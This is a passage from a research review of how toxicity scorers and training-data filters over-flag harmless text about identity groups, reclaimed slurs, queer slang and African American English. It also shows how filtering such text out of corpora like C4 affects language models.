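The rates vary so much between datasets that no single figure can summarize a service's performance. Perspective's results on Civil Comments may overstate how well it performs, since its developer, Jigsaw, published that dataset. On ToxiGen, Perspective had a low rate of false positives but failed to flag 75.4% of the toxic statements, many of which express prejudice without a slur or swear word.

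Google's service had the most extreme result for a single group. ToxiGen's test set contained 200 toxic and 200 harmless statements about Jewish people, and the service labelled 385 of the 400 as toxic, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. A company might choose such a sensitive setting if a person reviewed every flag, but an automatic filter with that setting would remove nearly everything about Jewish people.

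To find the causes of the false positives, the researchers estimated how much each word contributed to a score by masking words and scoring the text again. Identity terms such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Jews" were often among the words that raised scores most. Two of the researchers then read 928 false positives and sorted them by likely cause. Harmless mentions of a group made up 15% to 27% of the false positives from four services, but only 6% of Perspective's. Other common causes were slurs or swearing in a harmless context, and posts that described a hateful event without endorsing it. Between 6% and 9% of the false positives were counter-speech, in which someone objects to hatred, often by quoting it.

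In the same exercise, the two readers thought that 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives, and 10% of OpenAI's, were hateful. Some of the measured over-flagging therefore consists of cases where the label itself is doubtful.

Proebsting and colleagues had the same difficulty on a larger scale. They scored about 544,000 short texts, mostly online comments, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly film and TV episode summaries. For services that return a yes-or-no flag, they divided the false positive rate for each of nine identity groups by the rate for the whole collection. A result of 2 means the service wrongly flags harmless text about a group twice as often as harmless text in general. For Perspective and Google, which return scores, they divided median scores instead. The table shows the worst-affected group for each service.

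| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | LGBT, 1.58 | men, 1.22 |
| Google | non-Christian religions, 1.20 | non-Christian religions, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (flags) | non-Christian religions, 2.19 | men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard | white, 2.33 | non-Christian religions, 2.35 |
| Anthropic's Claude, prompted as a moderator | white, 1.97 | men, 2.96 |

Over-flagging clearly isn't confined to minorities, but the figures for men probably reflect violent plots rather than identity. The researchers counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds, and many of the wrongly flagged summaries describe shootings and other violence. OpenAI's endpoint flagged no harmless template sentences about men, so the mention of men is unlikely to be the trigger.

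Some of the short texts counted as false positives may not have been harmless. When the researchers read a sample of 50 false positives from OpenAI's endpoint, they judged that 23 contained biased speech against a named group. The dataset labelled these texts harmless, but a moderator might well have wanted to see them. Text about religious minorities probably attracts more borderline hostility than text about most other subjects, which would raise its ratio even if the scorer had no bias. The template tests avoid this problem because they use the same sentences for every group. In those tests, harmless sentences about non-Christian religions scored below average on Perspective and OpenAI and about twice the overall median on Google. Together, the two kinds of test support a firm conclusion for LGBT terms on Perspective and a weaker one for religion on most services.

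Replacing one scorer with another can also change which groups its errors affect. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) tested seven systems, including Perspective, OpenAI's endpoint and several general language models, on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences. The systems rated identical sentences markedly differently, especially for some of the 125 groups named in them.

### Why the speaker matters for reclaimed slurs

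Reclamation is the practice of taking a slur aimed at one's own group and using it without contempt, for instance as a proud label or a friendly form of address. "Queer" has been reclaimed so widely that it now appears in the names of university departments. "Dyke" is still widely taboo, although lesbians in many cities hold Dyke Marches partly to reclaim the word. Members of a group can disagree about a word, and some never accept it.

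A slur assigns someone to a group and conveys an attitude towards that group. When the speaker belongs to the group, listeners have reason to assume a different attitude. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) measured how much difference this makes. Transgender and non-binary annotators judged short posts containing LGBTQ+ slurs, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur targets and then that the author didn't. They considered 15.5% of the posts harmful in the first case and 82.4% in the second.

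A scorer that reads only the text has to give both versions the same score, so it will either wrongly flag the group member's post or miss the outsider's insult. Training can't remove this kind of error without information about the author. But many posts do contain clues to how the author means the slur, and errors that come from missing those clues are avoidable.

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) tests for avoidable errors. It contains short hateful and harmless sentences, grouped by the skill each requires of a hate speech detector. Some harmless sentences share a slur or swear word with hateful ones. Sabadin and colleagues reproduce several pairs, including "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". A reader can tell that only the first is hostile without knowing who wrote it.

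According to Sabadin and colleagues, *HateCheck* tested two language models trained to detect hate speech and two commercial services, one of them Perspective. All four labeled most of the harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs as hateful. Their accuracy on these sentences was between about 18% and 40%, and the commercial services did worst. But all four handled harmless swearing almost perfectly.

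*HateCheck* uses sentences written to probe for weaknesses, so it doesn't show how often such errors happen on a real website. Reclaimed slurs can be a small share of a service's mistakes because few texts contain them. In the 928 false positives that Hartmann and colleagues sorted, reclaimed slurs accounted for 10% of OpenAI's, 6% of Amazon's, 4% of Microsoft's and none of Google's or Perspective's. The share would be much higher in texts by people who use these words every day.

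### Drag queens and white nationalists

Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) report the best-known finding about reclaimed language in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* They used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens and by white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts received higher toxicity scores than the white nationalists'. The researchers attribute this partly to "mock impoliteness", the theatrical insults that drag queens exchange to build solidarity and practise coping with real hostility.

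The drag queens' accounts may score higher than the white nationalists' because Perspective rates the drag queens' jokes too high, the white nationalists' posts too low, or both. The second error is quite likely, given that Perspective missed three-quarters of the toxic statements in ToxiGen. A white nationalist who avoids slurs and writes like a newspaper columnist can score very low. The drag queens' accounts could then score higher even if Perspective treated them like anyone else who swears and jokes a lot.

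Comparing whole accounts also doesn't measure how many harmless tweets would cross a given threshold. To show over-flagging, a study would need to have people familiar with drag culture identify the harmless tweets, then compare the false positive rate on those tweets with the rate for other users who write equally informally. The finding does show that an account's toxicity score is a poor guide to how hateful its owner is, so a researcher who ranked accounts by Perspective score to find extremists would misidentify some people.

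### When the text shows who is speaking

Dorn and colleagues came closer to the test that the drag queen study lacked. They collected tweets by people who listed non-binary pronouns in their Twitter profiles and chose those that used a slur in an apparently harmless way, such as "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker". They replaced the slur with a gap to make 109 templates, then filled the gaps with eight different slurs to create a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. Six transgender or non-binary annotators labelled the posts, with two assigned to each. When they assumed that the author belonged to the targeted group, the two annotators agreed on 83% of posts.

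The researchers tested Perspective, Detoxify and three language models prompted to rate harm: GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The most revealing results are for 464 posts whose wording makes clear that the author belongs to the group being described. One template, for example, includes the words "some of us are actually really dumb". In the table, recall is the share of harmful posts that a system flagged, and precision is the share of flagged posts that were harmful.

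| System | Recall | Precision | Estimated false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.47 | 0.08 | about 20% |
| Mistral | 0.73 | 0.08 | about 30% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.87 | 0.06 | about 45% |
| Detoxify | 0.60 | 0.04 | about 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.93 | 0.05 | about 60% |

The false positive rates in the last column are estimated from the paper's other figures, because the paper doesn't report them. All the recall values are close to multiples of 1/15, which implies that about 15 of the 464 posts were harmful. Perspective's recall of 0.47 then means it caught 7 of them. With a precision of 0.08, it must have flagged about 88 posts, so about 80 of the roughly 450 harmless posts were false positives.

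These estimates change how to read the paper's main finding. Dorn and colleagues report that the systems perform worst on posts with clear signs of group membership, and conclude that the language models don't use those signs effectively. They base this on precision and F1, which combines precision and recall. Both scores fall when harmful posts become rarer, even if a system treats each post as before.

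The same calculation for all the posts, again assuming that the author belongs to the group, gives false positive rates of about 80% for GPT-3.5, 70% for LLaMA 2 and 40% for Mistral. All three models had lower rates on posts with clear signs of membership, though they still wrongly flagged far too many of them. The rates were lower either because the models responded to those signs or because those posts were milder.

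Explicit information about the author also helped, at least when it came with instruction. When the researchers told the language models that the author belonged to the group and gave them four worked examples with explanations, LLaMA 2's precision across all the posts rose from 0.19 to 0.40, which corresponds to a fall in its false positive rate from about 70% to about 20%. However, it caught only 78% of the harmful posts, down from 90%.

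The models' scores also depended more on the particular slur than the annotators' judgements did. Which of the eight slurs a post contained explained at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements, but at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores with the basic prompt. This would be expected if the models react partly to the word itself.

The false positive rates are probably higher than for reclaimed slurs in general, because the researchers selected tweets that Detoxify had already rated as highly toxic. This selection puts Detoxify at a particular disadvantage. Swapping slurs may also have produced sentences that nobody in the community would write. The three language models date from 2023 or earlier, and *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) has since audited how large language models moderate reclaimed slurs.

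### Queer slang beyond slurs

Slurs are only a small part of how LGBTQ+ people talk among themselves. *SLAyiNG* (Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2025) collects 3,405 harmless sentences from Reddit, film and television subtitles, and podcasts. Together they contain more than 500 slang terms, such as "slay" (to do something impressively) and "throw shade" (to insult someone subtly). One researcher labelled most of the sentences alone, and 33 volunteers then checked a sample and mostly agreed that the sentences were harmless.

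The researchers scored the sentences with two open classifiers at a threshold of 0.5. The toxicity filter for Dolma, a large public collection of text for training language models, flagged 7.8% of the sentences. Its makers had trained it on comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions. A version of HateBERT trained on ToxiGen to detect hate that avoids obvious words flagged 31.2%.

Sentences with reclaimed slurs generally scored highest, but some sentences without slurs scored just as high, including ones with "throw shade" and "drag family" (a group of performers who support one another). "Cunty", which praises confident femininity in drag slang, also scored high, and the researchers suspect that the classifiers score it as the ordinary insult. Many of the affected terms began among Black and Latino drag performers, so these errors overlap with the scorers' bias against African American English.

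The study has no matching set of harmless sentences without queer slang, so neither percentage measures over-flagging. Reddit users swear often, whatever their sexuality, and the classifiers would flag some of their sentences without the slang too. The 7.8% still matters in practice because it comes from a filter built to select training data for language models. At that threshold, the filter would reject about one in thirteen of these harmless examples of queer slang.

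## Why do these errors arise?

Scorers over-flag some groups' harmless text for four main reasons. The training data mentions certain groups mostly in abusive text. Raters misjudge some of that data. Neither the raters nor the scorer can see who is speaking to whom. Finally, the definition of toxicity leaves much to interpretation. These causes overlap, and many tests measure only their combined effect. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* names the site's users, the raters and the choice of comments as possible sources of bias, but doesn't separate them.

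### Abuse names some groups more often than others

Dixon and colleagues traced the high scores for sentences like "I am a gay man" to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In a test set from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. Applying these rates to 100,000 comments gives the following counts.

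| | Toxic | Harmless | Total | Share toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "gay" | 288 | 212 | 500 | 58% |
| Doesn't contain "gay" | 9,312 | 90,188 | 99,500 | 9% |

If a scorer's only information about a comment were that it contained "gay", it would minimise its training penalty by giving a score of 0.58. Even if every label is correct, a scorer can learn to treat a word as a sign of toxicity when abusers use it often enough.

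The same calculation gives about 48% for "queer", 38% for "homosexual", 19% for "Muslim", 11% for "black" and 6% for "heterosexual". These figures are rough because the published frequencies are rounded and some of the words are rare.

A scorer that uses the whole sentence could do better, but it needs harmless examples to learn from. At these rates, the training data would contain only about 270 harmless comments with "gay". Toxic comments also tended to be short, so a short sentence with an identity term was especially likely to be scored as toxic. When Dixon and colleagues added harmless Wikipedia text to balance the data for identity terms, the bias shrank. Adding the same amount of randomly chosen text didn't help. The original labels stayed the same, so these results are strong evidence that the choice of comments was a cause.

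Sampling can also affect how scorers treat dialect. The smaller Twitter collection that Sap and colleagues studied in 2019 began with a search for 1,000 terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech terms. Such a search finds AAE tweets mainly when they contain a listed word, so it misses most everyday AAE. This helps explain why only about 100 of the collection's 4,878 AAE tweets were labeled harmless, but it doesn't show whether the other labels were right.

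### How raters judge dialect

Sap and colleagues also tested whether raters judge AAE differently when they know it is AAE. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, a second also saw each tweet's likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Five people in each group rated each tweet. The table shows how often they answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

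| What raters knew | Could offend someone | Offends me |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tweet | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average for "could offend someone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both informed groups. For "offends me", only the information about race had a statistically significant effect, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

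The experiment shows that labels for AAE depend on what raters know about the author, but not which labels are right. The raters, three-quarters of whom were white, may have understood the tweets better with this information, or they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility noted in the paper.

### Raters' beliefs and identities

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found no significant difference in how offensive Black and white raters considered posts in AAE. If unfamiliarity with the dialect were the main problem, Black raters should have found these posts less offensive. The study asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts: five in AAE, five with swearing and five with anti-Black content. Participants also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment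 towards minorities, which the researchers use as a score for racist beliefs.

People with higher scores found the anti-Black posts much less offensive (a correlation of −0.51) and less racist (−0.57). They were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist (0.09), but not significantly more likely to find them offensive. Squaring the correlations shows that these beliefs account for about 26% of the variation in how offensive people found the anti-Black posts, but under 1% of the variation in how racist they found the AAE posts.

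A second study had 173 people rate 571 posts, with six ratings for each. This time the AAE posts could include swearing. Conservative raters found them somewhat more offensive, but the link between racist beliefs and higher offensiveness ratings fell just short of statistical significance. Together, the two studies are much stronger evidence that prejudiced raters cause scorers to miss racism than that they cause scorers to over-flag AAE.

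Attitudes to swearing may matter more for AAE. In the first study, people with traditional values found posts with swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25), though none of the posts was in AAE. Swearing accounts for much of the gap between dialects, so raters who dislike it could widen the gap even if they have no prejudice against Black people.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, studied raters' identities instead of their beliefs. They had three groups of Americans rate 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control group was neither. Five people from each group rated each comment, for a total of 382,500 sets of ratings.

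On average, the groups gave very similar toxicity ratings. The odds that the LGBTQ group would rate a comment as more toxic were only about 4% higher than the control group's, and the African American group didn't differ significantly from the control group. But disagreements in both directions partly cancel out in these averages. For about 12% of comments, the African American group's average rating differed from the control group's by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the LGBTQ group's figure was almost the same. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since each comment's average comes from only five ratings per group.

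One of the largest disagreements was over the comment "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family." Four of the five control raters called it toxic, but none of the LGBTQ raters did. The groups disagreed in the other direction about a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour, which all five LGBTQ raters and none of the control raters called toxic.

To see whether such differences affect a scorer, the researchers trained a separate model on each group's ratings and measured its BPSN AUC, which is low when harmless text about a group scores too high. For "queer", it was 0.90 with the LGBTQ group's ratings and 0.56 with the African American group's. For "homosexual", it was 0.96 and 0.54. The ratings probably caused the gap, since all three models learned from the same comments, but training each model several times would have made the result more certain.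 The results also suggest that hiring raters from one minority may do little to reduce bias against another.

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found larger differences between people. Its 17,280 participants rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board. The table shows how each trait changed the odds that someone would call a randomly chosen comment at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant.

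| Rater | Compared with | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Past target of toxic content | Never a target | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Not a minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

An odds ratio of 1.64 would raise a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic to about 41%. Women and men didn't differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals.

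The 1.64 for LGBTQ+ raters is far above the 4% difference that Goyal and colleagues found. Differences in how the studies chose and instructed raters may explain part of the gap. Goyal and colleagues' raters had to pass a screening test that explained the answers they got wrong, which would have taught them a common standard, whereas participants in the larger survey gave their own opinions. The studies also used different comments, so the comparison is only suggestive.

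LGBTQ+ raters are more likely to call a random comment toxic, so including more of them might raise scores for hostility that other raters overlook, as in the two comments above, even if it lowers scores for harmless text about LGBTQ+ people.

### What the text alone can't show

Even perfect raters couldn't remove every error from a scorer that uses only the text. Suppose people on a forum post the same greeting, containing a reclaimed slur, 100 times. In 80 of the posts, a member of the group the slur targets means it kindly, and in the other 20 an outsider means it as an insult. Raters who knew every speaker would label those 20 posts toxic. A scorer trained on those labels would learn to give the greeting a score of 0.2 every time, because the text is always the same. A threshold below 0.2 would flag all 80 friendly uses, and a threshold above it would miss all 20 insults.

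Suppose instead that the scorer had been trained on a different site, where outsiders wrote 80 of the 100 posts. The greeting would then score 0.8, and a threshold of 0.7 would flag every friendly use on the first forum. When the scorer has no information about the speaker, its score reflects who used the phrase in the training data.

A scorer that lacks context will miss some abuse as well as flag harmless text. In controlled experiments for *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, Madhyastha, Founta and Specia (2023) found that people judged more comments toxic when they saw the context. A reply such as "you would know" can look harmless until the reader sees what it answers. Information about a text's author had the opposite effect in the 2019 dialect experiment.

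### What counts as toxic?

Jigsaw's instructions to raters were looser than its public definition of toxicity, since rudeness alone was enough. The instructions, as quoted by Rieder and Skop, also included comments "otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion", while the definition on Perspective API's website uses "likely". The word "otherwise" suggests that the writers assumed rude comments drive people away, which may be why they saw no conflict with the public definition.

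That assumption is doubtful. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) in which hiding toxic content made people spend less time on social media. Some readers leave when they see toxic comments, while others stay and argue, so a rater has to guess which readers the instructions refer to.

Goyal and colleagues' full rating form, which they describe as the template from earlier work, has other gaps. It describes a non-toxic comment as "neutral, civil, or even nice", so a coarse but friendly comment doesn't clearly fit any level. It also has a box for comments that raters can't understand, with "gibberish, different dialect, etc." as example reasons. A rater unfamiliar with AAE could tick that box instead of working out what a comment means. If developers then excluded such comments, the scorer would be trained on fewer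 harmless examples of AAE.

Small differences in how a question is worded can change labels considerably. In the 2019 experiment, raters who saw only the tweet said that 42.5% of AAE tweets could offend someone, but that 26.9% offended them personally. This gap is larger than the effect of telling raters the author's likely race.

The word "toxic" also means different things to different people. In a pilot for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, 79 people described what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults, a third mentioned attacks on identity, and 19% mentioned swearing. Around one in ten mentioned off-topic or unconstructive comments.

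### Is disagreement between raters an error?

One view is that disagreement between raters is mostly error, which better quality control can reduce. Raters get tired, misread comments or click at random. In a blog post, Rob (2017) argued that such errors were unlikely to have spoiled Perspective's data. One in ten questions was a hidden test with a known answer, only workers who kept answering these correctly could continue, and ten people rated each comment. Rob put the chance of a deliberately bad or misinterpreted result at less than one in a million.

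These checks protect against carelessness. They are less useful against a misunderstanding that most raters share, because ten people who all misread a phrase will agree with one another. Hidden tests could make the problem worse, because if the test writer has misjudged a comment, raters who understand it correctly will fail.

The other view is that raters often disagree because they hold different views, so averaging their answers discards information. Hartmann and colleagues describe disagreement as a sign that people contest what toxicity is. The main evidence is that ratings vary systematically with people's beliefs and experiences, which random mistakes would not produce. Detailed instructions don't reliably settle the matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* points out that the makers of the two crowd-labelled Twitter collections gave raters detailed definitions, yet classifiers trained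 on those collections still over-flag AAE.

Both views are partly right. The survey of 17,280 people found some disagreement on 85% of comments, but the researchers had deliberately included more comments likely to divide people, so the figure for ordinary comments is probably lower. Beliefs and identities also leave most of the variation unexplained. The strongest correlation in *Annotators with Attitudes*, −0.57, accounts for only about a third of it. The rest could include mistakes as well as differences of view that the study didn't measure.

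Jigsaw records the share of raters who call a comment toxic, which preserves some of the disagreement but not the reason for it. A label of 0.4 could mean that four of ten raters misread a joke, or that the four raters from the targeted group recognised an insult the other six missed. A developer might want to lower the label in the first case and raise it in the second.

Accepting that raters hold different views doesn't require giving every view equal weight. People who score high on racist beliefs judge anti-Black posts consistently, but a scorer that learned their view would miss racism. Goyal and colleagues argue that members of the targeted group should have more say, but acknowledge that these members can disagree with each other or be biased against their own group. More labelling can't settle whose judgement should count, because that depends on what the scorer is for.

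### Identifying the causes from outside

Researchers who control the training data can test the causes separately. Dixon and colleagues changed the mix of comments, and Goyal and colleagues changed who rated them. Users of a closed system such as Perspective can change neither. According to Hartmann and colleagues, outsiders can't tell whether Perspective over-flags dialect because of who the raters were, their instructions or the texts they rated.

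Sampling and rating errors are especially hard to separate, because both can produce the same scores. In the table of comments containing "gay", the 288 toxic labels could all be correct, or raters could have labelled some harmless comments as toxic. The scorer would learn the same association either way. Word-swap tests can detect this association but not its cause. Finding the cause would require relabelling a sample of the original training comments, which is possible for Detoxify, whose training data are public, but not for Perspective's full collection.

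Missing context is easier to identify. A system that accepts only text can't take the speaker into account, and researchers can estimate the effect by asking people to judge the same posts under different assumptions about the author. Outsiders can also detect a mismatch between a company's definition of toxicity and its labeling instructions if the company publishes both. To measure how much the mismatch changed the scores, they would need to have people label the same comments under each version and then train a scorer on each set of labels.

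## What is lost when a scorer filters training data?

A data filter applies a scorer's errors to millions or billions of documents, and people rarely look at what it discards. If it discards more of the harmless text written by or about one group, a language model trained on the rest has fewer examples of that text to learn from. Several teams have measured the missing text in public collections, but fewer have trained models to test how its absence affects them.

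### Filtering by word list and by scorer

Most large collections of training text begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. C4's makers took the April 2019 snapshot and dropped very short pages, pages that weren't clearly in English and lines without closing punctuation. They also discarded every page that contained even one word from their word list. The list's compilers originally wanted to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words as people typed. The list includes "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs, among them the "-a" form of the n-word.

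A scorer-based filter rates pages or sentences and deletes those that score above a threshold. A good scorer could keep a page on sexual health that a word list would discard.

The amount of harmless text a filter removes depends heavily on the size of the unit it deletes. Suppose that one harmless sentence in 1,000 triggers the filter by mistake, and that one such sentence is enough to remove a page. A 20-sentence page then has a 2% chance of removal, and a 500-sentence page has a 39% chance. C4 shows the same pattern. Its word list removed about 8% of the pages that had passed the other rules (30 million of 395 million), but 21% of the tokens, which are words or parts of words. The average removed page was about 1,400 tokens long, more than three times the length of the average page that stayed.

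### What C4's word list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without its word-list filter. They assigned each page to the most probable of the Blodgett dialect classifier's four categories, then calculated how much of each category the filter had removed.

| Category | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English (AAE) | 42% |
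| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English (WAE) | 6.2% |

Suppose a collection starts with 1,000 pages in AAE and 100,000 in WAE. At these rates, the list leaves 580 AAE pages and 93,800 WAE pages. AAE's share of the collection falls from 0.99% to 0.61%, so a model trained on the same number of pages as before filtering would get about 38% fewer in AAE.

The list also removed pages about gay and lesbian life. Of the 22 kinds of identity mention the researchers checked, mentions of sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on discarded pages. The researchers read 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" and 50 that mentioned "gay", and judged 22% of the first group and 36% of the second to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

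Most of the discarded pages in those two small samples were therefore the kind of material the list targets. The percentages also aren't false positive rates, because they don't account for the harmless pages that stayed in C4. But they show that the list removed a substantial amount of ordinary writing. Dodge and colleagues found further evidence of this when they grouped a larger sample of 100,000 discarded pages by vocabulary. Only 31% of the pages were in groups that were largely sexual, and other groups were about science, medicine, law or politics. They recommend against using word lists to filter web text.

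### How far to trust the dialect figures

The dialect classifier was trained on tweets and works poorly on web pages. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested it on C4. They asked three native speakers of AAE, all with a background in linguistics or language technology, to check 1,054 pages that the classifier had labelled as AAE for any recognisable feature of the dialect.

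| Classifier's probability of AAE | Pages in C4 | Share with AAE features, according to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 120 | 23.0% |

The readers agreed with the classifier less often as its confidence rose. Many of the mislabelled pages were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. A rapper's name in a tweet is weak evidence about the writer's dialect, but a classifier that works word by word probably treats dozens of such names on one page as very strong evidence, even if the page contains no sentences.

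The 42% removal rate therefore applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles AAE tweets, and the true rate for AAE could be higher or lower. The readers found AAE features more often on pages that the list had discarded than on pages it had kept, which suggests that the list removes real AAE pages at a higher rate than pages that only resemble it. But the classifier recognises AAE partly by its swear words, so it probably labels some AAE pages without swearing as white-aligned. The list would keep those pages, so counting them would lower the rate.

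Even so, the list probably removes more AAE than WAE. It contains words that AAE speakers use harmlessly, and the gap between 42% and 6.2% is wide. Deas and colleagues repeated the count and found 447,032 pages labelled AAE without the word list and 280,604 with it, a loss of 37%. They also used a separate program to detect grammatical features, such as leaving out "is" and "are", and every AAE feature it covers was less common after filtering.

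The same counts suggest that the word list isn't the main reason C4 contains so little AAE. Even without the list, only about one page in 900 had the AAE label. Most everyday AAE is spoken, or written in places that Common Crawl doesn't reach.

Much of the AAE left after filtering misrepresents the dialect. The readers thought 51% of the pages with AAE features in the filtered C4 were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some of these were companies' social media posts imitating Black slang. At least 12% of the pages labelled AAE shared a run of eight or more tokens with published hip-hop lyrics. The readers also judged about 29% of the AAE left in the filtered C4 to be inappropriate for a language model to produce, and about a quarter to reinforce stereotypes, though they seldom agreed on which pages. Both problems were more common before filtering, so the list removed some text that AAE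 speakers might not want a model to imitate.

### Newer filters

Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters from more recent collections. They drew equal numbers of pages labelled AAE and WAE from RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and compared each filter's average scores for the two groups. Thirteen of the 16 filters, including Dolma's toxicity filter, were more likely to keep the WAE pages.

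This result is weaker evidence about toxicity scorers than it seems, because most of the 16 filters are quality filters, which favour text resembling Wikipedia, books or other chosen sources. The researchers also selected as AAE the pages that the dialect classifier rated at 0.8 or above, and in C4 fewer than a third of such pages had any AAE features. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" pages were keyword lists, which a quality filter ought to reject. A second test used more reliable AAE from interview transcripts, tweets and song lyrics. Eleven of the filters were most likely to keep the transcripts, but the test had no matching WAE text for comparison.

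Filters can also remove text about women more often than text about men. Stranisci and Hardmeier (*What Are They Filtering Out?*, 2025) searched Common Crawl pages from August 2024 for the names of well-known people and checked which mentions would disappear if a filter deleted the sentences it flagged. "Post-colonial" here means, roughly, people from formerly colonised countries and from minorities such as African Americans.

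| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Dolma's toxicity filter | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, an open scorer | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective, threshold 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The gap is clear for every filter except Perspective, whose figures are almost equal. It may not be a gap in errors, because nobody checked whether the deleted sentences were harmful. Among the Western women whose names disappeared, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, so part of the gap comes from pornography that the filters were meant to remove.

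The filters also flagged different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's filter flagged, although both are meant to detect offensive language. A developer who switches between them changes which text is removed as well as how much.

### What the model loses

Missing text matters only if the model is worse without it. Researchers usually measure this with the loss, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss on a text of *n* tokens is

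−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*

A loss of 2.30 means the model gave the correct token a probability of about 10% on average (strictly, the geometric mean), and a loss of 3.00 corresponds to about 5%.

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective, then measured the models' loss. The "least toxic" test pages scored below 0.1, and the "most toxic" scored 0.5 or more.

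| Pages removed | Pages left | Loss on least toxic pages | Loss on most toxic pages | Loss on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Above 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Above 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Above 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 |

With the strictest filter, the average probability the model assigned to the correct token fell from 10% to 8.5% on the least toxic pages, and from 7.3% to 3.0% on the most toxic. Overall, the model predicted text about as well as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage from its wider context, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%.

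Toxicity filters are meant to raise a model's loss on toxic text, but these filters removed far more than toxic text. A threshold of 0.2 removed 15% of C4's pages, although only 0.6% scored 0.5 or more. Perspective therefore rated nearly all of the removed pages as more likely harmless than toxic.

The researchers measured how much each filter raised the loss on text about and by different groups. For text about groups, they used Wikipedia sentences. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about female and male actors equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about female actors. It also rose more for sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. The rise was largest for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best, so this disadvantage came from the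 filtering.

The comparison between groups used tweets in African American English (AAE) and White-Aligned English (WAE), because the dialect classifier is more reliable on tweets. The unfiltered model was already worse at AAE, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77 for WAE, which means it gave the correct token less than half the probability on average. The word list used to filter C4, the training data, may have contributed to this gap. Filtering the data with Perspective raised the loss more for AAE than for WAE.

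This is the most direct evidence that a filter's bias can pass into a language model, but it is not conclusive. The strictest filter removed 78% of the pages, and a model trained on a random 22% of them might also have become worse, perhaps unevenly. The models are small by current standards, and the thresholds were much lower than Jigsaw recommends. The same kind of harm would probably be much smaller at a threshold of 0.9.

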